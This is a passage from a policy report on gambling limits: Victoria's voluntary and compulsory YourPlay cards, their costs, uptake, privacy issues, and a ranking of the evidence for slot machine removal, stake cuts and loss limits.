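Voluntary limits are also hard to use for the people who need them most. They have to recognise a risk, sign up before they start playing, and keep using the card when they most want to continue. Players in Victoria could carry on after reaching their limits, or play without a card at all. This kind of limit can remind people who have lost track, but it can't stop them if they decide to keep playing.

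Some people do want help with self-control, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found when they gave smartphone users a tool for limiting screen time. But those users did not have to ask for it at a counter in front of other customers. Whetton and colleagues recommended that anyone joining a venue's loyalty scheme be enrolled in YourPlay unless they opt out.

Among those who did use YourPlay, 24 to 29% said it made keeping to their limits easier. This is weak evidence that the cards work, because people who chose to use them were probably more determined to control their spending. The scheme cost an estimated 57.1 million Australian dollars over five years. Whetton and colleagues divided this cost between the scheme's two aims. The harm reduction share came to about 1,160 dollars for each gambler who experienced at least some reduction in harm, and the consumer protection share to about 3,940 dollars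 for each gambler who was better informed about their spending. Much of the cost was for equipment on every machine, so the cost per person would fall if more people used the scheme.

### Compulsory cards

On 14 December 2023, Victoria made YourPlay compulsory on gaming machines at Crown Melbourne, the city's casino. Players must set limits on time and losses. Anyone who reaches a limit cannot use the machines for 24 hours or seven days, whichever they chose in advance, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Keeping Patrons Safe From Gambling Harm* (2023). Crown Resorts' *Crown Melbourne welcomes carded play throughout Victoria* (2024) reports that over 400,000 people registered in the first year. Low use of the voluntary scheme was therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept a card when they needed one to play.

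Players could choose limits too high to affect them, so high registration does not show that the limits reduced harm. Between the system's introduction and July 2024, early faults also let 22 customers keep gambling after reaching a limit, according to the VGCCC, the state's gambling regulator.

Casino revenue figures are of limited use. Crown Melbourne's total revenue fell 4.4% in the year to June 2024 (The Nightly, *Crown Resorts trims annual loss to $165m amid ‘challenging conditions’*), but compulsory limits applied for only about half that year and only to machines. At The Star in Sydney, average daily revenue fell 20% after October 2024, when the casino had to introduce compulsory cards and a daily cash limit of A$5,000 (Shepparton News). Some of that fall may have been due to the cash limit or to customers who did not want to be identified.

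Casino customers can also gamble at a nearby pub. Victoria had more than ten times as many machines in pubs and clubs as at Crown, according to Vixio's *Victoria imposes tough restrictions on all slot machines*. Focus Gaming News reported that the state planned to extend compulsory cards to pubs and clubs and had scheduled a trial to begin in September. A useful trial would compare venues that have the cards with similar venues that do not, and check whether players moved between them.

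Other places have retreated from similar schemes. Tasmania planned a compulsory card with preset loss limits for its gaming machines but later shelved it. The Canadian province of Nova Scotia required a card on its video lottery terminals but let players decide whether to set limits, and eventually abandoned the system. These cases provide little evidence about whether compulsory limits work, because Tasmania never introduced its scheme and Nova Scotia mainly tested compulsory identification.

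Privacy is a more serious objection to a compulsory card than to a limit on stakes, which can apply without anyone knowing who is playing. Whetton and colleagues found that concerns about government monitoring were one obstacle to YourPlay. Victoria also offered anonymous cards, but a player who has reached the limit on one can ask for another, so a binding personal limit needs some way of recognising the player. A law could still allow operators to use the resulting records only to enforce limits and detect harm, not for marketing.

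### Which limits have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for removing widely available slot machines. After Norway did so, revenue, participation and helpline calls all fell sharply, and a study of former players found fewer gambling problems. Each result has weaknesses, but they are not the same ones, and the drop in revenue was too large for other recorded gambling to have replaced most of it. Removal is also the harshest measure for people who enjoyed the machines without gambling problems.

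In 2019, Britain cut the maximum stake on betting terminals by 98%. There is strong evidence that this reduced losses on the affected games, but much weaker evidence that it reduced people's total losses or their gambling problems. Because the cut was so large, it is a poor guide to what a modest limit would do.

Compulsory loss limits come third. They limit total losses directly, and a strict limit covering every operator would necessarily reduce legal losses among people who would otherwise exceed it. It is unclear how many of them would gamble illegally or abroad instead, and Norway introduced its limits alongside too many other changes to tell. The review by Delfabbro and King, described in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, suggested that compulsory limits might be the only effective kind, but that high-risk gamblers might go elsewhere to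 avoid them.

The evidence for Britain's online speed and stake limits is weaker still. Both limits were too loose to change most play, so their small apparent effects are weak evidence that speed and stakes are unimportant. Operators could test stricter speed limits by randomly assigning customers to a minimum of 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds per spin and comparing their losses over several months. Bank records could show whether the slower groups spent more with other operators.

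Voluntary limits rank last for reducing harm across a population. They may help the people who use them and impose almost nothing on anyone else. But YourPlay's evaluation is good evidence that a voluntary card will have little effect when players have to ask for it and venues profit if they don't ask.
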